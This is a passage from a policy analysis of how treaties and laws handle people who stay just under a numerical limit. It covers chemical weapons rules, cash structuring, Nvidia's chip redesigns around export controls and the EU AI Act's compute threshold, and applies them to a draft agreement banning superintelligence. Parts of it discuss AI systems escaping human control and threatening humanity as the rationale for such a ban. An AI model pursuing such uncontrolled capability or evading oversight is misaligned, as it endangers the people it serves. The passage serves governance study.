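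The vote was 85 to 10, according to an agency report in LatestLY, an Indian news site. Palestine abstained because of how the decision was made but did not object to its aim, according to its statement published by the OPCW (2021). Russia did object, and its envoy complained to TASS, the Russian state news agency, that the decision names no chemicals although about 10,000 such substances exist, many with uses in farming and medicine. The Russian Foreign Ministry said that the change required a formal amendment and that such steps would make the treaty "amorphous". Slides by Dando (2020), a specialist in biological and chemical arms control, quote Russia's own proposal to define "law enforcement purposes" and related terms and then amend Article II. Russia had also demanded definitions during the talks on the BWC protocol.

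Accounts differ on whether the decision changed the law. Walker-Nederkoorn told the conference that it created no new obligations, and *OPCW* (Quinn, 2021), a summary of the meeting, quotes South Korea's delegate making the same point. But the US State Department said the vote had effectively ended an exemption that some countries used to conceal offensive work, according to Lokmat Times. If there was such an exemption, Russia had a point about procedure. The sponsors' account is easier to defend, because the treaty required from the start that types and quantities fit the purpose, and the conference only worked out what that means for one kind of chemical.

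The outcome depended on the procedure, because the conference can decide a matter of substance by a two-thirds vote, while a single vote against defeats an amendment. But the majority's interpretation did not persuade the minority. FDD (2023), a policy brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, reports that Russia and its allies refused to accept any reference to the decision at the convention's 2023 review conference.

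### Tear gas in howitzer shells

Tear gas and pepper spray raise the same question about a milder class of chemicals. The convention calls them riot control agents and defines them as unlisted chemicals that quickly irritate or disable people, with effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. Police may use them, but Article I forbids their use "as a method of warfare".

In 1994 the US ambassador to the negotiations, Stephen Ledogar, told the Senate that the treaty defined riot control agents separately to show that they were not chemical weapons. On that view, the only restriction was the ban on using them in war, so an army could stockpile any amount of tear gas in any form.

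In a reply printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996), Harvard law professor Abram Chayes, biologist Matthew Meselson and R. Justin Smith point out that the treaty defines toxic chemicals to include any that temporarily incapacitate people, as every riot control agent does. The general purpose criterion therefore applies to tear gas as it does to any other toxic chemical.

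They test this on a stockpile of howitzer shells filled with tear gas. The shells have no industrial or medical use. A few might help train troops in gas masks, but that would not require a stockpile. Police do not use howitzers for riot control. The only remaining use is in war, so the shells are chemical weapons and their owner has to declare and destroy them, even if nobody has ever fired one. Under Ledogar's reading, the same shells would have been legal until they were used in battle.

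The weak point of the argument is the separate rule in Article I, which would be unnecessary if the criterion already covered tear gas. The United States had long claimed that the Geneva Protocol did not apply to tear gas, and Chayes and his co-authors think the drafters made an implicit rule explicit to stop anyone from making the same claim about the new treaty. This explanation is plausible, and the text supports it, since the definition of a toxic chemical does not exempt riot control agents.

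Countries that agree on the criterion could still disagree about particular uses. A presidential order from the 1970s allows American forces to use tear gas in some defensive situations to save lives. Chayes and his co-authors think tear gas is lawful against rioting prisoners of war, who are no longer fighting, but unlawful against enemy soldiers sheltering behind civilians, because driving the civilians away serves a military aim even if the motive is humane. When the Senate approved the convention in 1997, it made its consent conditional on keeping the order unchanged, so the United States decided for itself in advance what counts as a method of warfare.

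A purpose test can also be hard to apply to delivery systems. Shang and colleagues describe launchers, vehicles and drones that can spread riot control agents over wide areas, and report that Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on protesters at the Gaza border in 2018. A drone is harder to classify than a howitzer shell because both police and armies can use it.

### Defence that looks like attack

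The BWC also depends on a permitted purpose that a government can stretch, because defending against a germ weapon may require knowing how one works. On 4 September 2001, six weeks after the United States rejected the BWC protocol, The New York Times revealed three secret American projects.

- In Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet designed to scatter germs. It used harmless substitutes for the germs.
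- In Bacchus, the Pentagon built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert out of commercially available equipment, to learn whether terrorists could do the same and what traces they would leave. The factory made harmless relatives of anthrax.
- In Jefferson, the Pentagon's intelligence agency planned to make a genetically modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to see whether the American vaccine worked against it.

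The government said that all of this was defensive and therefore lawful. That argument is strongest for Jefferson, because testing a vaccine needs only a little of the strain and Article I permits agents that have a protective justification. But somebody who wanted an anthrax weapon that defeats vaccines would start with the same strain and the same test.

Clear Vision is harder to defend. Article I's exception for protective purposes applies to agents and toxins, but not to weapons designed for hostile use. Critics argued that a bomblet is a weapon whoever builds it, and some officials who knew of the project had the same doubts. Its defenders answered that the copies lacked parts such as a fuse, and that the CIA's purpose was to understand a threat. But in its dispute with Switzerland, the United States itself had said the ban covered items whose design showed that they could have no other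 use, and a bomblet for scattering germs comes very close to that description.

Bacchus probably broke no rule, since it involved neither a dangerous agent nor a weapon. But an inspector who found it would have seen a secret plant with small tanks and scattered purchases, much of what had made Al Hakam in Iraq look suspicious.

Critics objected to the secrecy as much as to the work. BWC parties have agreed to exchange annual reports that, as Shang and colleagues note, cover current biodefence activities. The United States had not included these projects in its reports. If it had, other governments could at least have asked questions. No party called a formal meeting over the projects, and no BWC body has ruled on the bomblet.

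### Who gets to interpret the words

The argument for broad wording is that it gives evaders no fixed limit to stay just within and does not need rewriting as science advances. Experience with the CWC supports the second point. The ban covered Novichoks before any schedule listed them, and the 2021 decision covered a whole class of chemicals without an amendment.

The claim about deterrence is weaker. Vague rules deter people who expect somebody else to interpret them. A chemical company that faces a regulator and a criminal court will keep well away from doubtful cases, and may give up some legitimate work. A government with no court above it interprets the rules for itself, and there is no sign that Russia in 2002 or the CIA in the 1990s thought it was breaking a treaty. Vagueness therefore restrains private persons, who are left uncertain about what is allowed, as Scalia complained, far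 more than it restrains the states that could build an arsenal.

Chayes and his co-authors wrote in 1994 that the criterion "would have little force" if each state could judge whether its own purpose was permitted. They were especially worried about law enforcement, because a state has to declare the chemicals it holds for riot control but not those it holds for other police work. Other governments might therefore never learn that a chemical existed, let alone what it was for.

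Exact definitions are not an obvious remedy, because a list of forbidden substances would again have shown governments what they could safely use. The CWC has an advantage over the BWC because it has a body that can interpret the text by majority vote, although that body took nineteen years after the theatre siege to do so. The BWC's review conferences work by consensus, so a government under suspicion can block any reading that would condemn it.

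Chayes and his co-authors proposed a compromise between a fixed list and free judgement. They would have kept the broad purpose of law enforcement but added a test of the type of chemical, which outsiders could apply. Except in court-ordered executions, police could use a chemical on people only if it met the treaty's definition of a riot control agent, which requires its effects to disappear soon after exposure. They proposed this rule eight years before the Moscow theatre siege, and it would have excluded the gas used there. But Russian commanders would then have had nothing stronger than tear gas when they stormed a theatre that the gunmen had wired with explosives, and Russia could reply that even more of the hostages might have died.

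## What do existing laws against staying just under a limit show?

Under the chemical and biological weapons conventions, whether a substance is prohibited depends on what someone wanted it for. Some laws in other fields require proof only that a person arranged matters to escape a limit. That should be easier to prove, since the accuser need not show any plan to do harm. American banking law has used such a test since 1986. Officials who run American export controls and the EU's AI law have also had to deal with people who stay just under a limit, and they have tried other remedies.

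### Cash in small amounts

American banks must report to the Treasury any cash transaction above $10,000. Congress created the system in 1970 to help investigators trace criminal profits, and customers who wanted to hide their money learned to split deposits to stay under the limit.

The simplest splits can be caught by adding the deposits together. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, a bank must add up all the cash that one person pays in during a business day, at any of its branches, if it knows that the transactions are by or for the same person. Deposits of $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon therefore count as one reportable deposit of $11,000. The rule does not combine them if the second is made the next day or at a different bank.

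In 1986 Congress made it a crime to do this deliberately. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids anyone to structure, or split, a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reports, even if the money comes from a legal source. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another law or the splitting is part of a larger pattern of illegal activity.

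The Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) concerned what an offender must know. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash, and an official told him that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque. The casino provided an employee to take him round the local banks. The banks had the same duty to report, so he bought eight cheques for $9,500 each and paid off $76,000 of his debt.

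A jury convicted Ratzlaf, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction by five votes to four. The law punished only people who broke it "willfully", and the majority took this to mean that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew that splitting cash to prevent a report was illegal. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that people split cash for many reasons. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week instead of a larger sum once, hoping to avoid a tax audit, and somebody else might fear that a report would attract burglars. She also cited a tax of 1862 on cheques of $20 or more, which the Court had said a debtor could lawfully avoid by writing two cheques for $10. Justice Harry Blackmun replied for the minority that anybody who splits tens of thousands of dollars to prevent a report knows that the government regulates cash, and can hardly complain of a lack of warning.

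The ruling badly damaged enforcement. The Justice Department's *2033. Structuring*, a section of its manual for prosecutors, explains that agents had generally not collected evidence of what suspects knew about the law, so prosecutors had to drop many pending cases. Courts also received a large number of petitions from people whom juries had already convicted. Congress removed the word "willfully" about eight months later, in September. Prosecutors now have to show that the defendant split the cash, knew about the banks' duty to report, and meant to prevent a report.

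A bank statement can provide much of that proof, since a run of deposits at $9,500 suggests both the act and the reason for it. This made the law easy to enforce against people whose money had no apparent link to other crime. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, examined a random sample of cases from 2012 to 2014 in which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had seized money for structuring through civil procedures, which require no criminal conviction. Auditors could identify the source of the money in 278 cases, and in 252 of them (91 per cent) they found no sign that it came from or was used in a crime. The IRS had established tax offences in only 21 of those 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

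Most of the owners ran businesses that take a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations. Agents generally relied on the pattern of deposits and spoke to the owner only after taking the money. TIGTA found that 54 owners gave realistic explanations, but in 43 of those cases it found no evidence that agents had considered the explanation. Only one of the 252 owners contested the seizure until a judge ruled, and she won because the government had missed a deadline.

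The IRS announced in October 2014 that it would stop seizing honestly earned money in structuring cases unless there were exceptional circumstances. According to Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money*, Congress wrote a similar limit into law in 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or if the owner split it to hide some other crime. The law limits seizures by the IRS, but structuring itself is still a crime. Proof that someone was avoiding a report had turned out to be poor evidence of anything worse, and for seizures Congress in effect went back to the test used in the weapons conventions, which is the person's purpose.

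The offence also requires that somebody has divided a larger sum. A drug dealer who has only $8,000 to deposit and deposits it all at once has not structured anything, although he may have broken other laws.

### Chips redesigned around the rules

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed one only if it exceeded two limits, one on processing power and one on the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both. Nvidia reduced the connection speed of each to 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600, left the processing power unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built DeepSeek-R1.

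BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023, and its new rule took effect within days, without the usual 30-day wait. The rule dropped connection speed from the test. The main measure became the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an A100 this is 312 times 16, or 4,992, above the new limit of 4,800.

The second new measure, performance density, divides that score by the area of the chip, which prevents a manufacturer from selling several small chips in place of one large one. A quarter of an H100 would score about 3,950 and fall under the main limit, but it would have the same density as a whole H100, more than three times the density limit. In effect, BIS anticipated split training and set a limit to stop it at the level of the chip.

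Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It scored 2,368, and the controls for a chip of its density began at 2,400. Its memory was faster than the H100's. Fast memory makes a chip good at running finished models, but neither of the new measures included memory. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip with similar memory or connection speeds, but that summer the government agreed to grant licences. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who oversaw the 2023 rule, had warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day", though her department had taken about eleven months to deal with the A800.

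### Controls that ignore the chip's performance

The same export regulations apply a purpose test alongside their numerical limits. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that these "catch-all" controls require a licence to export "any item" if the exporter knows that it may serve a weapon of mass destruction or a foreign military-intelligence agency. A&O Shearman, another law firm, adds that this applies even to items that are not on the government's control list. An H20 or an ordinary desktop computer can therefore need a licence because of how the buyer will use it.

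On 13 May 2025 BIS explained how this applies to AI. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers training for companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries on an American list of restricted destinations. It gives three examples of conduct that may need a licence:

- selling advanced chips to a cloud company, anywhere, that will use them to train models for such a customer;
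- putting chips that a cloud company already has to that use;
- as an American, giving support or services to such training.

The requirement applies in each case only if the person knows that the model will serve a weapon of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement sets no FLOP minimum. It is probably the closest thing in current law to a purpose clause for AI training, although it restricts suppliers and does not govern what a Chinese laboratory may do with its own equipment.

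The test depends on what the supplier knows, and BIS interprets that broadly. The law firm Hughes Hubbard, which expects more enforcement on this basis, says knowledge includes being aware of a high probability. In its statement, BIS warns companies not to "self-blind", or avoid finding out, and refers them to a list of warning signs. The accompanying guidance recommends extra scrutiny of data centres above a certain size, but a seller who knows the purpose is not protected just because the buyer is small.

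BIS still publishes the statement, which it issued as an update to earlier advisory opinions when it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to ration chip exports by country. The duties come from the older end-use controls, so they would remain if BIS withdrew the statement, which is not itself a regulation. The statement's effect is hard to judge from outside, because an exporter who turns a suspicious customer away leaves no court record. A seller would have little to notice if a government trained a general-purpose model under the name of an ordinary software company and then gave it to its spies.

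### Numbers that lose their aim

Within a few months, Nvidia built a chip that complied with the 2022 rule but defeated its purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, treats such failures as a general weakness of rules for new technology. Legislators often cannot measure what they care about, so they regulate a proxy that they can measure. A proxy can be wrong in some cases and still be worth having. The article borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. The purpose of a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is safe driving, but some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. The limit is still a better rule than "drive safely" because everybody can follow it and the police can enforce it.

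Technology can make a numerical limit wrong in most cases. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of any computer capable of more than 195 million operations a second, to keep powerful machines away from foreign weapons designers. Ordinary computers soon passed that speed, and the government raised the limit repeatedly, to 85,000 million by the end of 2000, more than 400 times the original figure. By then engineers had learned to link large numbers of ordinary machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so anybody could exceed the limit by combining computers that were below it. The government nevertheless kept controls based on that measure until 2006. The hundred small AI sites would use the same method over longer distances.

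The article also gives an example from arms control. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids its parties to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so it was arguably never in orbit. It could approach the United States from directions that American early-warning radar did not cover. Negotiators explicitly named such missiles in the SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified. The example suggests that a limit set in exact words can be evaded in the same way as a numerical one.

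Inflation has lowered the real value of the $10,000 limit for reporting cash transactions. In 1970, $10,000 was worth something like $80,000 today, so the limit now covers far more ordinary business than Congress intended. Benesch's *The “Streamline Act” Seeks to Raise Reporting Thresholds* describes a Senate bill of October 2025 that would raise the limit to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation, and Hill (2026), in *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*, reports that the Treasury also wants looser requirements. But the Treasury has lowered the limit for some businesses along the Mexican border, where it suspects drug cartels of moving cash. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*, an order in force since 3 September 2026 makes businesses such as money changers in certain areas report cash transactions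 of $1,000 or more. The order also encourages them to report customers who seem to be splitting sums to stay below $1,000, which suggests that officials expected people to evade the lower limit too.

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways at once. Better methods make small runs more powerful, and cheaper chips let more people afford runs above the threshold, including people whose models are no longer remarkable. The article illustrates the combined effect with the cost of training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy, which fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021.

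Not every numerical limit becomes outdated. The Chemical Weapons Convention's ceiling of one tonne for nerve agents and similar chemicals is about as sensible now as it was in 1997, because a tonne of sarin kills as many people as it did then. A limit becomes outdated when the relation between the number and the harm changes, and with compute it changes every year. The article recommends frequent review, quick updating and a statement of the law's purpose in its text, so that courts know what the number stands for when they interpret it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise says that a compute threshold needs a way to update it. Stating the law's purpose does not, however, ban anything that the number permits.

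### Europe's presumption

The EU AI Act has several safeguards in case its training threshold stops matching the capabilities it stands for. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and take on extra duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, but it may argue that its model is an exception.

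The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, compute, test results and number of users. This power could matter for models like DeepSeek-R1, whose training took less than half the compute set by the EU threshold. The Commission can change the threshold as methods and chips improve.

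The Act applies the threshold to a cumulative total, and the Commission published guidelines in July 2025 on how to calculate it. Developers must count the main training run, called pre-training, any later training meant to improve the model before release, and the compute they use to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. If a developer uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 2 × 10^24 on synthetic data and 1.5 × 10^24 on further training, each stage is below the threshold, but the total of 1.05 × 10^25 exceeds it. The guidelines also treat anything the same developer does to a model after pre-training starts as work on the same model, so renaming it partway through does not restart the count.

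Work by a second company is harder to count. The guidelines generally make a company that modifies somebody else's model responsible as a developer only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. This spares thousands of small firms that adapt models for their own use, but evaders could pass a model along a chain of companies, each adding slightly less than a third. The one-third figure is only indicative, and EU courts have the last word on what the Act means, so the Commission could still argue that the chain was a single developer if it discovered the connection between the companies.

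There is little practical experience with these rules, because the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and the Act delayed the Commission's power to fine their developers for another year. The Act also does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. It compares models with the most advanced ones, so a model could become less notable as others overtook it while remaining just as dangerous. Most importantly, the Commission judges a model's capabilities once it exists, which is too late for a ban on creating it.

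### Which remedy caught what

The table shows which evasion each remedy dealt with and which it failed to prevent. The purpose test has two rows because a ban on escaping a limit and a ban on a harmful use had different results.

| Remedy | Example | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better number | Chip rule of October 2023 | The A800 and H800, and small chips meant to replace a large one | The H20, designed to the new number |
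| Counting rule | Same-day cash totals; the EU's cumulative compute | Splits that one bank or one developer can see in its own records | Splits over several days, banks or unconnected companies |
| Capability-based designation | EU AI Act | In principle, strong models trained with little compute | Models that do not exist yet, or that the regulator cannot examine |
| Purpose test: escaping a limit | Ban on structuring | Cash splits that the counting rule misses | Activity that is really below the limit |
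| Purpose test: harmful use | End-use export controls | In principle, any chip, however weak, that a seller knows is for a forbidden use | Buyers who hide their purpose from the seller |

Revising a numerical limit works against evasion that regulators can already see. BIS knew what the A800 was because Nvidia sold it openly and published its specifications. Someone secretly splitting a training run would publish nothing, so treaty officials might lower a threshold several times without learning whether the changes had affected that person.

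The ban on structuring has the best record against splitting, partly because banks record every cash deposit, large or small, and must report suspicious patterns. An investigator who wants to know whether a customer split $76,000 can get the statements and add up the deposits. The limit only determines which transactions the bank reports automatically. The MIRI draft agreement has no equivalent for a site with sixteen chips, which nobody has to register, so an investigator would have no statement to request. If a cloud company rented out the chips, its billing records might serve the same purpose, but a government that owns its hardware has no outside company keeping such records.

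Staying just under a limit is also weaker evidence of evasion than it seems, because many honest people do it to avoid the paperwork, as the tax auditors found among the restaurants and petrol stations. If sixteen chips is the most that anyone can own without registering, universities and start-ups will buy sixteen, and a prosecutor who treats that number as suspicious will mostly find them. Data passing between sites, or a shared set of parameters, would be better evidence because it would show that the sites were parts of one job. With that evidence, however, a counting rule would already cover them. The purpose test would mainly help where evaders, like the customer who comes back the next day, had divided the job in a way that the counting rule did not define.

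Of the remedies in the table, only capability-based designation and the ban on a harmful use cover training that really is small. Capability-based designation can't apply until the model is finished. The ban can apply earlier, but it requires proof of the intended use. American exporters at least know which uses to look for, because the regulations name them.

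## What could a purpose clause for AI training say?

A treaty on AI training would have to name the purposes it forbids, as the American export regulations do. The MIRI draft agreement does this in its first article, and several later articles also depend on the actor's purpose. Before adding a purpose clause, a drafter would need to know what these articles do not cover below the draft's numeric limits.

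### What the MIRI draft already forbids

Under Article I, no party may "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" artificial superintelligence (ASI) "by any means". Article II defines superintelligence as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The words "seek to" cover failed attempts, and Article I sets no minimum size, so a government would break the agreement as soon as it set out to build such a system, even with 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the amount at which monitoring begins.

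Article I also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Agreement". The phrase "as described in this Agreement" ties this wider duty to the later articles, but Article IV(3) lets anyone conduct training below 10^22 FLOP "without oversight or approval". An accused government would argue that this permission covers small runs whatever their purpose. Its accuser would reply that the article only removes oversight, just as a chemical plant below the declaration limit is exempt only from the paperwork. The accuser has the better reading, but the draft does not state which article prevails. Adding a sentence saying that nothing in Article IV permits what Article I forbids would settle the point.

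Because an aim is hard to prove, Article II(2)(a) of the draft assumes that AI development is aimed at superintelligence if it violates the limits in Article IV and the coalition's technical body has not authorised it. A developer who secretly trains a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP cannot defend himself by saying he only wanted better translation software, because the draft has no procedure for rebutting the assumption. The assumption does not apply to a developer who uses 9 × 10^21 FLOP, which is within the limits, so an accuser has to prove the aim from documents or witnesses.

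The assumption therefore operates only where the training is already unlawful. It matters because Article XII allows governments to use force against activities "aimed at" superintelligence. If there is credible evidence that a state is conducting such activities in breach of the agreement, or imminently intends to, any other party may take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks on AI projects and military strikes on AI hardware. These are a last resort, and other measures, such as sanctions, must be tried first except in emergencies. Training above the limits is assumed to be aimed at superintelligence, but for training below them, a government would be deciding whether to attack based on its own estimate of what another government wanted.

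Article V deals with people who arrange their chips to avoid attention. Under Article V(2), anyone may keep a small set of chips unregistered, but may not link it into a larger cluster, move it between sites "to defeat monitoring" or use it for prohibited training. Article V(3) gives governments 120 days to register larger clusters and gather them into declared facilities, and forbids them to break up, hide or reassign chips to escape that duty. A government that divided a 1,600-chip data centre among a hundred ordinary buildings would clearly be in breach. The wording fits less well if the government buys its chips sixteen at a time after the agreement takes effect, because the article refers to chips that would "no longer" count as a cluster, and these chips would never have counted as one.

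Scher and colleagues foresee that people might assemble clusters from loose chips, so the draft requires governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. They considered requiring registration of every such chip but decided against it because they expect few loose chips to remain once governments have listed all the clusters, and because whistleblowers may report new ones. Another paragraph of Article V bars governments, whatever their purpose, from spreading AI chips over so many places that nobody could monitor them all.

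Article VIII restricts research, and its current text is closer to a purpose test than an earlier version was. That version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricted all research on "distributed or decentralized training methods". Every large model trains on many linked chips, so that wording covered much ordinary engineering. The current text restricts research on such methods only if they would allow someone to develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. It also adds a restriction on research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the compute thresholds.

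The phrase resembles the CWC's "specifically designed" munitions and has a similar gap. Suppose a university develops a way to train models over home internet connections so that volunteers can take part. Nobody optimised the method for evasion, but an evader could use it. The words about unmonitored facilities might still cover it, if somebody could show that the method was powerful enough. But the article governs research, so it would not cover a developer who only uses a published method.

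Article VIII does have a good rule for divided projects. Governments may not help with prohibited research in any way, including by funding it, hosting it, teaching it or supplying chips. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments has to stop the part on its own territory. The CWC's ban on helping anyone break the treaty works the same way, since each part can be judged unlawful without adding it to the others.

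### The case for numbers

Despite these articles, the draft relies mainly on numbers. Its commentary on Article IV justifies this by noting that numeric caps are common in international agreements because they prevent disputes over the meaning of qualitative language. The commentary's example is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons and so did not have to agree on what counted as an unreasonably large bomb.

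The United States and the Soviet Union argued about measurement instead. Outsiders had to estimate the size of an underground explosion from seismic waves, and in the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two sides agreed on better ways to measure. A numerical limit does not prevent accusations, but better instruments can settle whether a test exceeded it, while no instrument could have settled whether a test had a peaceful purpose.

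Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also prefer a FLOP limit as the trigger for a pause. They reject tests for dangerous capabilities as the trigger because such tests cannot detect dangers that nobody has thought of. They also leave out technical measures such as memory speed, which they consider too complex and variable to give a clear signal. They do not want to rely solely on end-use rules, because they want to intervene before anyone has trained a powerful system.

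Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body may also lower the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change lasts thirty days unless the coalition's Executive Council approves it for longer. The coalition could use this power if better methods made small runs more dangerous, but the burden would fall on ordinary users. If the monitoring threshold fell to 10^21 FLOP, a research group would need inspectors' approval for a job that sixteen H100s could finish in about 17 hours, under the draft's assumptions.

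*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a ban on AI training above a fixed amount of compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals, reports that the limit was 10^21 FLOP, the lowest in the review, and that the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise it. This limit would make most of the small runs in question unlawful without any inquiry into purpose, but it would also ban a large amount of harmless work.

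### A ban on the aim

A purpose clause would let a treaty keep a higher number and still forbid the small runs that matter. The simplest kind forbids an aim. As an illustration only, an end-purpose clause might read:

> No Party shall train an AI system with the aim of producing a prohibited system, or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so, however little computation the training uses.

The clause would be effective against a government that wrote down its plans. If a defector brought out an order to build a superintelligence on sixteen chips, other states could show a violation without settling how much FLOP was used. The clause would add little to Article I except through its closing words, which would remove the doubt about Article IV(3).

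However, a "prohibited system" would need a better definition. The MIRI definition depends on whether an AI could destroy humanity, which no company would list as a goal and nobody could safely test. A company's plans might well include a system that does AI research without human help, and Scher and colleagues want the agreement to stop development before that point too. An annex that named such abilities would give investigators something to look for in documents.

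A more basic objection concerns developers who have no such plans. People who keep sarin to use on others mean harm, so the holder's purpose separates dangerous stocks from harmless ones fairly well. But an AI developer who only wants a program that writes better software than a rival's may still create a system that nobody can control. Scher and colleagues explain that this can happen because training adjusts a model's parameters automatically, and nobody can set them by hand to give the model a chosen goal. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) concludes that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. Experts disagree about how likely that is, but the objection holds as long as catastrophe is a real possibility.

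On this view, the identity and motives of the developer hardly matter. In *International treaty for global compute caps*, an online discussion of the Miotti and Wasil treaty, a commenter opposed any exemption for an international research body because a system that escaped human control would be equally dangerous whoever had built it. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI agreement, raise the same concern about a protocol from the 1990s that forbids soldiers to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people. They point out that its wording would not stop anyone from making such a weapon by accident. Their own agreement has to prevent accidents as well, so they added the words about activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence.

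The end-purpose clause would also encourage companies to change how they describe their work. Scher and colleagues note that many AI companies openly say they want to surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. The clause would cover those companies at first, but their lawyers would then tell them to describe the same training as work on a better assistant. The evidence of their aim would disappear without any change to the project.

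Drafters can meet part of the objection by prohibiting a result regardless of the developer's motive. A company that wanted a benevolent superintelligence to cure diseases would breach such a clause, as would an army that wanted a weapon. The accuser would have to show only what the developer was trying to make. Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention takes a similar approach to sarin. Governments agreed that almost nobody needs it and allowed states to have it for only a few purposes.

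The clause does not cover a developer who never expected the result. To do so, it would have to replace "with the aim of producing" with something like "with the aim or the foreseeable result". *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues more generally that states control chemical and biological agents because of their effects, and that they should regulate AI by its "intended use and foreseeable effects" rather than by the hardware used to train it. The EU AI Act uses similar wording in a different context, forbidding companies to sell or use certain manipulative AI systems "with the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour.

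"Foreseeable" works well when people share a body of experience. Any chemist can foresee what a release of chlorine will do to a crowd. The MIRI drafters chose compute thresholds because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. If a court accepted this, it would find that a developer could not have foreseen a superintelligence from a run of 10^21 FLOP, and the clause would cover nobody. If it instead held that every improvement foreseeably leads towards superintelligence, it would outlaw most AI research, a far larger overreach than the chemical weapon charge against Carol Anne Bond. The word would be more useful if research improved predictions, or if the annex listed warning signs, such as a small model that beats much larger ones.

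The published proposals differ over how much to rely on intention. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, from the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a ban on the "deliberate development of superintelligence". The word "deliberate" excludes accidental development, but the plan's ban on dangerous capabilities would not depend on intention. PauseAI, another campaign group, combines a limit of 10^25 FLOP with a rule about models that developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4. The group concedes that capabilities are hard to predict and that the rule may be hard to enforce. Many models have surpassed GPT-4 since its release in 2023, so a benchmark of this kind becomes outdated much as a numerical threshold does.

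Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, whose proposal Scholefield and colleagues also review, would prohibit development above a level of "unacceptable risk" until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. This rule uses neither a numerical threshold nor the developer's motives, so it covers well-meaning developers, but it depends on who decides which risks are unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a mixture in which developers above a compute threshold would have to submit to audits, and a network of government AI safety institutes could pause their work if the risks were unacceptable. This resembles the CWC's use of schedules to decide where inspectors go, except that nothing in the recommendation forbids dangerous work below the threshold.

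A ban on results needs careful limits too. *A Narrow Path* proposes a rule forbidding AI systems that improve other AI systems. A critic argued online that such a rule would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. The team behind the plan replied that the rule applies only to systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation, as in training, and exempts code that people write themselves. That leaves out much ordinary software, but a developer could still dispute whether the ban covers a system that combines the two.

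All of these proposals come from researchers and campaigners. Scholefield and colleagues (2025) list joint texts from governments, including principles from the OECD and the G7 and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights. Many such initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles, and none of those texts forbids training a model for a particular purpose. The MIRI draft appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. In its abstract, Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

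### Requiring a justification

The BWC offers a way round the well-meaning developer, because its main clause does not mention intention. An illustrative justification clause on the same pattern might read:

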